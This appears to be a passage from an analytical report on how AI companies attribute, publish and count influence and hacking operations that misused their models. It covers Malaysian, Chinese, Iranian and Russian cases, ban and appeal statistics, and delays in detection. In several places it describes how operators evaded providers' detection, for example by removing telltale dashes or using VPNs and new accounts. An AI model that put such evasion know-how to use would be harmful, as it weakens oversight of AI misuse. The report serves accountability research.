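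#### The Malaysian platform

Anthropic found "clear links" between the Malaysian election platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The platform had data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies and controls for how many artificial views to give a target. One request was for a million views for the account of the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim.

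CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* pointed out that Anthropic didn't identify who made that request or who paid for the work. Anthropic also didn't establish any connection with Anwar or his office. A customer could have ordered the views, or the company could have been preparing a demonstration. The company was seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator at some point, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

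Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* described the whole operation as supporting the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The fabricated dossiers against an opposition politician fit that description, but even a campaign that helps Anwar may come from someone outside his office. In 2025 Malaysiakini, a Malaysian news site, uncovered at least 263 accounts that boosted him on Facebook and linked them to an official in his party's youth wing. That network isn't evidence about the Turkish platform, but it suggests that the platform had many possible customers.

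#### Provincial clients in China

OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes the operators as likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. OpenAI named neither the company nor the provinces. It also didn't say how it identified the employer, though the users had uploaded a report on their objectives and asked ChatGPT to polish others.

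OpenAI does not specify which client ordered which work. The same accounts produced English comments about American electricity prices and tried to harass Chinese dissidents, including Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li". One client may have wanted both, or different clients may have ordered them. The company running the accounts may also have posted some material just to make them look established. OpenAI's wording supports the claim that a government contractor probably ran the campaign, but not the claim that a provincial government asked for comments about data centres.

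OpenAI was more cautious in "Tech and Tariffs", where it couldn't tie the users to a particular institution. The users asked for risk assessments of protests, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai, among other police matters. A police officer might need such assessments, but so might a company that sells reports to the police.

#### Recruiting informants in Syria

In the Uyghur case, someone working in Chinese used Claude to analyse conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator was trying to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, and offered the targets money for information. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies during live conversations.

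There is some evidence that the operator was a contractor. The same user drafted bids and brochures for a surveillance platform aimed at Chinese government bureaus, which a security agency would be less likely to do. Anthropic had only low confidence in this conclusion.

The evidence of state involvement is that the operator looked for targets with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic argues that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. That is a good argument about what the operator hoped to do, but a contractor could have collected the names first and looked for a buyer later.

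Anthropic's wording is also ambiguous. The company says with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security "rather than a state security organ acting directly". The low confidence most naturally applies only to the choice between the two, which would mean the work served state security either way. But elsewhere Anthropic calls the operation only "government-aligned", so a cautious database entry would record the state link without a confidence level.

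### What the hedging words mean

OpenAI uses "likely" throughout its June 2026 report without defining it. It applies the word to where the accounts came from, who employed their users and whether accounts on X were fake. Anthropic doesn't define "high confidence" or "low confidence" either when it explains how it investigates influence operations, although it does explain the Breakout Scale there.

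American intelligence agencies have a public standard for these terms, Intelligence Community Directive 203. It defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. It treats confidence separately, as a judgement about the quality of the evidence and reasoning. A weather forecaster with excellent data can be highly confident that the chance of rain is 50%. When an AI company writes "high confidence", a reader can't tell whether it means that the conclusion is very probable, that the evidence is good, or both.

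Undefined words are especially troublesome when an attribution has several steps. The probability that the whole chain is right is

P(country) × P(operators) × P(employer) × P(sponsor)

where each probability assumes that the previous steps are correct. If every step is 80% likely, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 55% per step, it falls to 9%. A chain of four "likely" steps can therefore be more likely wrong than right. Real cases are often better than this, because one good document, such as a signed employment contract, may settle several steps at once. But a "likely" attached to the country shouldn't be carried over to the sponsor.

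"Consistent with" is weaker than "likely", because it means only that the evidence fits an explanation, and it may fit others equally well. In one hacking case, Anthropic described an operator's methods and targets as "consistent with" Russian state espionage. It also said its attribution was consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. The second statement adds more because it compares two investigations, though it would add less if Anthropic had started from those reports. "Aligned with" is even weaker evidence of sponsorship, because it means only that the operation serves someone's interests, whether or not they asked for it.

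Hedges also disappear in translation. Infobae's *Anthropic desarticula una campaña con IA para influir en la opinión pública* (2026) rendered "high confidence" in the UAE case as "total seguridad" (complete certainty). It also wrote that senior Emirati officials had coordinated the operation, whereas Anthropic had described senior officials as intended recipients. NDTV kept the original wording. Anthropic made the mistake easier by calling the operation "UAE-directed" in its heading, without a hedge.

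### How an attribution can go wrong

#### VPNs and planted clues

VPN use is weak evidence of who a user works for, because OpenAI doesn't allow access to ChatGPT from China and ordinary customers there also need a way around the block. Investigators therefore have to rely more on language, which is an imperfect substitute. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and sometimes posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States. Many real immigrants also write in Simplified Chinese, so the operation's work reports are better evidence than the language.

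An operator could also plant clues to frame another country. This is harder in private chatbot conversations than in public posts, because the operator would have to keep up the deception through months of dull office work that they didn't expect anyone to read. That protection is getting weaker because providers have been publishing details of such conversations since 2024, and a careful operator now knows that investigators may look.

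Official-looking documents are easier to fake. The user in Bangui used original design files to forge documents from the Central African Republic's gendarmerie and defence ministry. An investigator who found only those forgeries might have blamed the wrong government.

Technical skill used to be another clue, since only a well-funded team could run a complex hacking campaign. Anthropic says sophistication no longer reliably shows who is responsible, because AI lets individuals do work that once needed a team. The case for blaming a state is therefore weaker than it was a few years ago if it rests mainly on how sophisticated the operation was.

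#### Operators who boast

OpenAI didn't name the sponsor of "Dark Clark", whose operators looked for events they could take credit for. Contractors have a similar reason to exaggerate their connections. The Malaysian platform's documentation described it as "military-grade", and its dashboard showed engagement in the millions for a senior official's account, a figure Anthropic couldn't verify. A client's name in similar sales material would deserve the same suspicion.

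Casual remarks about a job are usually more believable than sales claims, but they are much weaker evidence about anyone other than the speaker. In a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, one user disclosed being an information security officer for the state. That is useful evidence about that user, but it doesn't establish who employed the rest of the group.

#### Agreement mistaken for direction

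Propaganda that helps a government or party may come from its staff, a sincere supporter or a company seeking favour. The fake news operation in Bangladesh consistently promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and some of its stories also suited Indian interests. An investigator who relied on the content alone could have blamed either the party or a foreign government. Anthropic found no evidence that the party had directed or funded the work, or that any state had directed it.

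The French agency LKM is a similar case. A small part of its output was about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and those articles typically supported the country's government. Anthropic saw signs that someone with an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda may have been paying for the coverage. It couldn't confirm who had commissioned the articles, and it found no evidence that a government had directed them.

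A simple calculation illustrates how little agreement proves. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a government directed a campaign. All campaigns directed by that government praise it, but so do 80% of the other campaigns under consideration. After the investigator sees the praise, the probability becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 35%

The praise has barely changed the answer. Now suppose that investigators find government payment records in 30% of directed campaigns and, through error or forgery, in 1% of the others. One such record would raise the original 30% to

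(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 93%

Payment records are much rarer than praise, which is partly why so many attributions stop before the sponsor.

### Denials, mistaken identity and criticism

HNGN reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was unfamiliar with OpenAI's June research but firmly opposed what it called groundless attacks on China. In its reply, the embassy didn't dispute any particular piece of evidence or address OpenAI's narrower claim about "Data Center Bandwagon", which concerned a private company and provincial clients.

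Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, issued a more specific denial on 11 September, the day after Anthropic published its report. It said that it had taken no part in the activities described and that they were outside its mandate (quoted in Haizan, 2026, *Laporan Anthropic*). The denial is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which the Turkish company wanted the regulator as a client but apparently didn't get it.

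It is still not known who paid for the operation. UMNO, a party in Malaysia's governing coalition, called on the authorities to find out who had controlled and funded it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic爆黑客滥用AI操纵马国选民影响选举*. CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign* reports that the communications ministry told parliament on 17 November that the regulator was seeking more information from Anthropic.

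Six days later, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the investigation had made no progress because Anthropic hadn't replied. Malaysiakini's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* adds that an opposition member asked her about the million artificial views for Anwar. Teo called that a separate issue from Anthropic's allegations, but the request for those views appears in Anthropic's case study. The request is also one of the better leads to a customer, if Anthropic can tell from its logs who made it.

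In Turkey, the accusation spread to Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, a company that Anthropic hadn't named but that also uses the initials BBS. Sözcü's *Tehdit raporunda ortaya çıktı* and Halk TV's *“Türk şirket yapay zekayla seçimlere müdahale etti” iddiası!* both combined its name with that of BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the company Anthropic had named. Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri said that it had nothing in common with the web domain in Anthropic's report except a similar name. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* printed this statement under a heading that said the Turkish company had denied the claims, and quoted no reply from BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri.

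A column in the newspaper Yeniçağ, *Yapay Zekâ Destekli Psikolojik Operasyonlar*, made the reverse mistake by attributing Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri's denial to the accused company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. A researcher who relied on the column would wrongly record that the accused company had answered the charge. Anthropic's publication of the domain at least gave Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri something concrete to dispute, but a company registration number would have made the mix-up less likely.

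The column's broader criticisms are fair. It argued that an AI company policing the misuse of its own product is both investigator and accused, and that a company's name is hard to clear once the international press has circulated it. Sözcü reported a related criticism from John Thickstun of Cornell University, that AI companies are making value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight. In the same article, Anthropic responded that it had blocked the misuse it found and shared information with the authorities. Sharing information can provide an outside check on an attribution only if investigators receive enough evidence to test it. Malaysia's regulator was still waiting in late November.

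## What gets published and what is left out

Most abuse of an AI model never becomes a case study. First a person or an automated system must flag the activity, then someone must investigate it, the provider must ban the accounts, and someone must decide that the case is worth writing up. Operations drop out at every stage, and providers give overall figures only for bans and published cases.

| Stage | Why an operation may get no further | Overall figures |
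|---|---|---|
| Used the model | Nobody notices it | None, because the provider can't know |
| Flagged | Staff have no time for it, or it looks innocent | None |
| Investigated | The evidence is too thin for a ban | None |
| Banned | The case is too routine to write up, or too sensitive | Anthropic counts accounts every six months; OpenAI occasionally counts networks |
| Written up | | Readers can count the cases |

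The number of cases that readers see is

cases = operations × P(flagged) × P(investigated) × P(banned) × P(written up)

where each probability applies only to operations that got through the stage before. Suppose a provider flags 50 of 100 operations, investigates 60% of those, bans 90% of the ones it investigates and writes up a third of the bans. Readers see nine cases. If the provider then hires another writer and covers two-thirds of its bans, they see 18, although the amount of abuse hasn't changed.

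In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they used it for scams. OpenAI must have had some estimate of how often they used it for scams to work this out, but it published only the ratio.

Many bans happen without an investigation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. People can't have examined most of them individually, so software must have made many of the decisions, or staff must have banned accounts in large batches.

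Developers also tend to write up unusual cases. Anthropic wrote that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) presented a sample of cases chosen to show the variety of what the company had disrupted. If a provider bans 30 copies of one scam and a single operation that does something new, a report meant to show variety might include one of each. The cases in a report are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of abuse is, and tests of a detector on those cases have the same bias.

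### The published totals

A few totals cover more than the case studies do. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* gives the latest total for influence operations that OpenAI has disrupted. For hacking, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses accounts that Anthropic had banned.

| Provider | Total | Period | What it counts |
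|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 20 | January to October 2024 | Operations and deceptive networks it disrupted |
| OpenAI | Over 40 | February 2024 to October 2025 | Networks of all kinds that it "disrupted and reported" |
| OpenAI | 30 | Early 2024 to October 2026 | Influence operations only |
| Anthropic | 832 | March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts banned for cyber misuse, where it had enough detail |
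| Anthropic | 11.4 million | January to June 2026 | Accounts banned for any reason |

OpenAI's three totals count different things, so their rise and then fall may not reflect a real trend. The 2024 total covers everything OpenAI disrupted that year, which may include operations it never described publicly. The 2025 total covers networks it both disrupted and publicly reported, including scams and hacking. The 2026 total excludes scams and hacking.

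It's also unclear how OpenAI counts actors who come back. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five ChatGPT accounts whose output appeared on sites and accounts belonging to two Iranian operations that OpenAI had reported the year before. OpenAI could count this as one network, as two operations, or not count it as new at all.

Adding the companies' totals together would count some actors twice. For example, after reading Anthropic's March 2025 report, OpenAI linked an influence operation in it to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

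The 832 hacking accounts are the largest set of banned accounts that either company has described in any detail. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found them. Staff summarized each account, then matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions. Guru and colleagues call the accounts "just a subset" of those Anthropic investigated and banned, selected because they had enough detail for this matching.

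That selection probably favours persistent users, since an account that Anthropic closed after one request would leave little to match. The median of 16 techniques per account therefore describes well-documented hackers, who may be more active than the typical hacker. The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so someone with ten accounts might count as ten actors. The 832 accounts therefore can't be converted into a number comparable with OpenAI's 40 networks.

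The study's main finding about change over time has a similar weakness. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this increase, according to the study.

Better detection could explain the entire increase in the higher-risk share. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk hackers used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 10% of both groups in the first half, it would have found 100 and 50, and the higher-risk share would be 33%. If it then improved its detection of higher-risk hackers from 10% to 25%, it would have found 100 and 125, and the share would be 56%, even though the hackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues also point to more requests for help inside networks that hackers had already entered, but better detection of those requests would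 produce the same increase.

Anthropic's general ban totals are even harder to interpret. They combine violations of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, without a breakdown. A student who signs up from an unsupported country and a member of a state hacking team each add one to the total. Resellers with thousands of accounts add far more, so the increase from 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 may have little to do with the number of people misusing Claude.

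European Union transparency rules don't supply the missing information. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers automated detection and reports from users, but only for certain features of the Claude.ai website. The report probably leaves out Claude Code, a programming tool that 80% of the hackers in the 832-account study misused.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

Appeals are the main public evidence about precision, the share of bans that were correct. Anthropic published counts of bans and appeals in *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and updated them in January 2026. No AI Lockout, a campaign for banned users, also gives the number of appeals for late 2025 on its website, citing Anthropic's figures.

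| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

In late 2025, Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans on appeal, about 3% of the appeals it received. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000, or about 11%. Successful appeals grew about 25-fold, while bans grew about eightfold. Anthropic may have issued more mistaken bans, reviewed appeals more carefully, or reversed some bans out of leniency. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

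The bigger problem is the roughly 11 million bans that nobody appealed. Suppose that every successful appeal corrected a real mistake and that Anthropic was right to reject the others. If *e* is the share of mistakes among the bans without an appeal, then for early 2026

precision = 1 − (42,000 + 11,002,000 × *e*) / 11,400,000

If none of those bans were mistakes, precision is 99.6%. If 1% were mistakes, it is 98.7%, and if 10% were, it is 90%, which would mean more than a million wrongful bans. The appeal figures are the same in all three cases.

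It's hard to guess what *e* is. Criminals who use throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, so most of the people who stay silent may deserve their bans. But an innocent user of the free service may open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Someone who unknowingly reached Claude through a reseller has no such login and may never learn of the ban.

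We would learn very little about coordinated operations even from a good estimate of *e*. If all 832 hacking bans had been mistakes, they would equal only 0.007% of the 11.4 million. A useful appeal figure would cover only the accounts that investigators had linked to an operation, because one mistaken link can lead to dozens of wrongful bans. Anthropic doesn't report appeal figures separately for those accounts.

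### Can outsiders check a case?

The sharpest dispute on this question concerned Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report described how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to automate much of its hacking.

Security specialists complained that they could do very little with Anthropic's report on the hacking campaign. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report had no indicators, such as server addresses or malware files. He also said the hackers used only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often humans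 had intervened and where the model had made mistakes.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to share them with the public. This reasonably answers the complaint that Anthropic left defenders unprotected, at least for defenders with such agreements. Private sharing doesn't help a hospital without an agreement, or a researcher who wants to know whether the report is true.

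Critics also pointed to better examples. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity's report included indicators and described a group that used language models and had suspected links to China. In October 2025, OpenAI also described accounts that overlapped with this group. In at least one case, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Volexity had studied the attacks and OpenAI had seen the prompts, so readers could compare two reports based on different evidence.

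Anthropic later released some of the missing detail. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the Chinese group had used 30 ATT&CK techniques and run Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. One critic quoted by The Stack had asked for this kind of mapping. This makes the group's methods easier to understand, but defenders still can't work out which servers to look for from a list of common techniques.

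The hacking cases in the September 2026 report are much more useful to defenders. For its Russian espionage case, Anthropic named seven pieces of malware and one operator's online handle, and added a section of indicators. For a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters, it listed three aliases, a Telegram bot and a domain that imitated the French national police.

The criticism may have encouraged Anthropic to publish more, but the two cases also differed. The Chinese group relied heavily on open-source tools that legitimate testers use too, so a list of them would have caused many false alarms. The Russian operators had their own malware, which gave Anthropic more to name. Server addresses would have been useful in both cases.

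Outside evidence also supported part of the Russian case. The operators had broken into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that delivered malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, two months before Anthropic's report.

Indicators can confirm only what happened outside the model. A defender who finds the Russian malware on a ministry's laptop has good evidence of an intrusion, but no evidence that Claude helped build the malware. Checking that would require access to the provider's logs. Social media companies have given outsiders similar access. Twitter used to release sets of posts from state-linked accounts, and Meta shared data with outside researchers before it removed a network. Most of those posts were already public, but chatbot conversations are private, so an AI company would probably have to limit access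 to a few trusted reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

### Reasons to withhold details

Providers have good reasons to keep some things private. An operator's conversations may contain stolen records or messages from people who have done nothing wrong, and victims may not want publicity. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic described but did not name an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records. Naming it would have made the claim much easier for a journalist to check, but would have harmed the airline.

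Publicity can also teach operators how to avoid detection. After people had spent months discussing long dashes as a sign of AI-written text, OpenAI found that a scam network had asked ChatGPT to remove them or had removed them by hand. If a provider explained exactly how it had linked a cluster of accounts, it could expect the next operator to avoid the same mistakes.

The risk that operators will adapt is a better reason to withhold detection methods than to withhold old indicators. The Russian operators in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware and to rebuild it if they did. A published description of one file might therefore be useless within days. Sharing the description privately at once would help defenders more, and publishing it after the operators had abandoned the file would do little harm.

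Legal risk is harder to assess from outside. A company could sue if a report wrongly accused it, and police may ask a provider to withhold information during an investigation. Both are plausible reasons for vague wording about contractors and their clients.

None of these reasons explains why OpenAI often omits the number of accounts in a cluster. The operators already know how many accounts they lost, and the number identifies nobody. OpenAI gave the number in the Iranian case of February 2025 but left it out of its August 2026 report on the Burke Institute, and CNA noted that it was missing again in October. Publishing the dates of bans would also be harmless in most cases, and would let readers calculate how long an operation had lasted.

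### What the companies stand to gain

According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic sells access to a closed model, so it could benefit from such rules. LeCun wasn't neutral either, since Meta released open models and stood to lose from the rules. His accusation doesn't identify an error in the report. The report's lack of verifiable detail is a stronger criticism because it applies whatever Anthropic's motives were.

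Anthropic has a more direct commercial interest when it accuses competitors of copying Claude. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the September 2026 report accuses seven Chinese labs of this. The same week, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies. Their accusation is valuable support for Anthropic's if they had their own evidence, but much less valuable if they relied on what American AI companies had told them.

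OpenAI had an interest in both of its June 2026 cases. "Data Center Bandwagon" attacked the building of data centres, which OpenAI needs for its models, and X accounts that OpenAI connected to "Tech and Tariffs" spread false claims about ChatGPT. A report that ties criticism of an industry to a foreign government can make domestic critics look suspect, even if it doesn't accuse them.

At an OpenAI event two weeks later (OpenAI, 2026), Albert Zhang, who worked on the cases, said that Americans had been worried about data centres long before the operation began. He joked that some of the posts had three views, probably his own, Nimmo's and the operator's. These statements are credible partly because they make the threat to OpenAI look smaller.

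OpenAI was less careful elsewhere. The event's host, from its global affairs team, asked whether Americans were getting a taste of life in mainland China by suddenly opposing things that might deliver life-saving cures. In the case study, OpenAI gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest impact rating but wrote that an operation against a private company in a strategically important industry "should raise concerns". That concern had some basis, since outside researchers had earlier found Chinese campaigns against companies trying to reduce dependence on China for rare earths.

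Nimmo said at the event that exposure makes life harder for operators who want to stay hidden, which is one reason for OpenAI to publicise posts that almost nobody had seen. His best example was a 2024 operation that went offline for about ten weeks, but he attributed the interruption to the ban, so it isn't evidence that publishing the case helped. Brandt argues that regular reporting by AI labs would also create a public record of foreign influence, give journalists and researchers leads, and help other companies act.

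She wants the labs to make this reporting routine, as social media companies have. A fixed schedule and a standard set of figures would also give the labs less freedom to publish only when a case suits them.

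## Operations found late, by others, or again

Some of the cases providers publish include activity they missed for a time. The best example is "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026. Articles under its invented names had been appearing in real news outlets since at least July 2025.

### "Bogus Bylines"

The operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries. In *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană*, Moise (2026) names them as Ervin B. Hoskins, Noah Lamington, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ericka Feusier, Jenny Williams and Alice Johnson. Some had social media profiles to make them look real.

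The users prompted ChatGPT in Persian and connected through VPNs. According to Moise, they pasted in an article in English, asked for changes, and had the model check the result against their chosen outlet's rules. They then asked for an email pitching the article to an editor. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States, Iran and Israel, and many stressed what the war was costing Americans.

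OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, an average of six or seven a month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they became more frequent after the US-Iran war began in 2026. The number of outlets is less certain. The Straits Times quotes OpenAI as saying "roughly a dozen", while Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), a Washington Post story in Spanish, attributes a figure of at least 20 to OpenAI. The direct quotation is the safer source. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of the articles, about a fifth of the total.

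Infobae reports that in September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, printed a column by "Hoskins" about the war's lasting cost to Americans. It came from PeaceVoice, a small progressive organisation in Oregon that had been sending the paper columns for years. The Star's editor, David Adlerstein, usually left these out because most of his readers are Republicans, but he found this one thoughtful. He knew PeaceVoice, so he didn't check the author. PeaceVoice's director, Tom Hastings, had seen only legitimate criticism of the war in the column and nothing especially favourable to Iran.

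OpenAI's online checking tool identified the author's photograph as made by the company's own image generator, and Instagram's transparency page placed the Hoskins account in Iran. An editor who had made either check would probably have become suspicious.

Anyone can post in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, so the pieces there didn't need an editor's approval. KJZZ found them still online on the day of OpenAI's report. Two days later, Infobae reported that both Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor had removed the fake authors' work, so researchers may need archived copies.

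The requests to ChatGPT would also have looked ordinary, since a freelancer whose first language is Persian might well want help with an English opinion piece and a note to an editor. The same users writing as seven different people would be much more suspicious, but an investigator would have to compare several conversations to notice that.

OpenAI already knew about the tactic. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) covers the Chinese articles in Latin American newspapers. The earliest "Bogus Bylines" article that OpenAI found appeared five months later.

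### Why time to detection is hard to calculate

The first "Bogus Bylines" article appeared in July 2025 and the last 15 months later, in October 2026, according to CNA and The Straits Times. Neither outlet reports when the operators began using ChatGPT or when OpenAI banned them, so the time to detection can't be calculated from their coverage.

The operators may have started using ChatGPT well after July 2025. OpenAI counted articles by their bylines, and the operators pasted in text that already existed, so they could have written and pitched the first few articles without ChatGPT. The date of the ban is just as uncertain, because an outlet may print an article weeks after receiving it. The published dates fit a time to detection of about 15 months, if the operators began in June 2025 and lost their accounts in September 2026, but also one of about five months, if they began in March 2026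 and lost them in August 2026.

Other cases have the same problem. The domains in the French LKM network dated from mid-2025, but a domain's age doesn't show when its owner first used Claude.

Providers may also notice an operation before they ban it. In a case OpenAI reported in October 2025, WhatsApp had banned fake investment groups linked to a scam centre, probably in Cambodia. The scammers then began generating messages that blamed the bans on false reports by a competitor, and an OpenAI investigator received one of them. If the scammers were still using ChatGPT to write these messages, somebody at OpenAI was already following the scam before the company banned them. Time to detection would then include the time spent investigating.

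Exact dates would still not give a fair average. Suppose that ten operations start on the same day. The provider bans five of them after two months, and the other five are still running undetected after a year. The published cases give an average of two months, but the average for all ten is already

(5 × 2 + 5 × 12) / 10 = 7 months

and it keeps rising until the provider finds the rest.

### When outsiders publish first

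If outside researchers describe an operation before the provider does, the provider may have missed it, or it may have already banned the accounts without publishing a report. Providers often publish months after banning accounts.

In August 2025 the Philippine news site Philstar reported on fake X accounts that belonged to "Nine–emdash Line". OpenAI later explained that these accounts had kept operating after it banned the people behind them from ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't publish its case study until October, so a reader in September could reasonably have concluded that it had missed the operation. Philstar had found accounts that X had failed to remove, which shows that a ban from ChatGPT may do little to an operation's accounts elsewhere.

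The timing was even closer for the Chinese hacking group that both Volexity and OpenAI described. Volexity published its report on 6 October 2025, and OpenAI published the next day. OpenAI had almost certainly started its work before Volexity's report came out, since it could hardly have found the accounts, investigated them and written up the case overnight.

Outsiders can also discover an operation without finding any misuse of a model. The security company Trellix described attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, and OpenAI later banned Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with those attacks. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's report.

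Google is more likely to have really missed a case reported by the security company Trend Micro. One man posed as an American patriot in an influence operation, posting in bursts around events such as Donald Trump's indictments and election win. From September 2025 he switched first to AI-generated images and then to text written entirely by AI. He used a set of Python scripts, which he called "Quantum Patriot", to instruct Gemini to play an American veteran. He also used Gemini for help with hacking and stealing passwords.

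This is much better evidence than the style of the posts, because a script has to specify the service it calls. Trend Micro described the AI phase as still under way, so Google apparently hadn't stopped him by then. Google may still have noticed him and banned one of his accounts, but failed to keep him out because it didn't recognise the next one.

Outsiders rarely have an operator's code, and even obviously machine-made text may not reveal which company's model produced it. When it doesn't, nobody can say which provider, if any, missed the account. Infobae reported that in 2025 Business Insider and Wired withdrew articles by a "Margaux Blanchard" that were apparently written by AI, and that it wasn't clear who was behind them.

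Researchers outside the companies probably also find some operations more easily than others. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, describes campaigns that post large amounts of repetitive, low-quality material and get little engagement. The repetition makes them relatively easy to spot. A few plausible opinion pieces a month, each in a different outlet, are much harder to connect, so a list of operations that outsiders found first would probably underrepresent operations like "Bogus Bylines".

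The Kenya and Central African Republic cases are clearer evidence of a miss, because Anthropic itself says its investigations followed outside tips. Covert tests could be even better evidence, since the testers know which accounts are theirs and when they opened them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests in 2026, but they involved single users and were too few for statistics, so they can't show how often providers miss a coordinated group.

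### Actors who came back

OpenAI has caught one Iranian operation, STORM-2035, at least three times. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes the first set of accounts, which OpenAI banned in August 2024. They produced articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen fake people on X. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites. The second set was among the five Iranian accounts that OpenAI reported in February 2025.

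OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (June 2025) describes the third set. The users prompted ChatGPT in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts on X then posted while posing as residents of the countries they discussed. The comments were very similar to those in the first case, and an actor who keeps the same habits is easier to recognise.

The Russian operation "Stop News" changed more. When it returned, its operators generated far fewer images than before. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, dated the drop to the period after Meta and OpenAI published their reports, so the operators may have been reacting to the reports. The operation still used websites posing as the same African and British news outlets, and still mixed propaganda with advertising, including adverts for unlicensed online gambling. According to OpenAI, this mix is consistent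 with a marketing company that sells covert campaigns alongside ordinary work.

They had also begun making news videos. They would give ChatGPT a long Russian text, ask for a script, have it translated into French, and request a description and hashtags. By January 2025, three months after OpenAI first exposed the operation, one TikTok account that carried such videos was showing an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia. This suggests that the exposure hadn't interrupted the wider operation for long, though it doesn't prove that the operators were back on ChatGPT in January, since they could have written the early scripts another way.

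The second investigation also corrected the first. OpenAI had rated the operation Category Three in 2024 because of its apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers showed that these partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two, so datasets that use the 2024 rating need updating.

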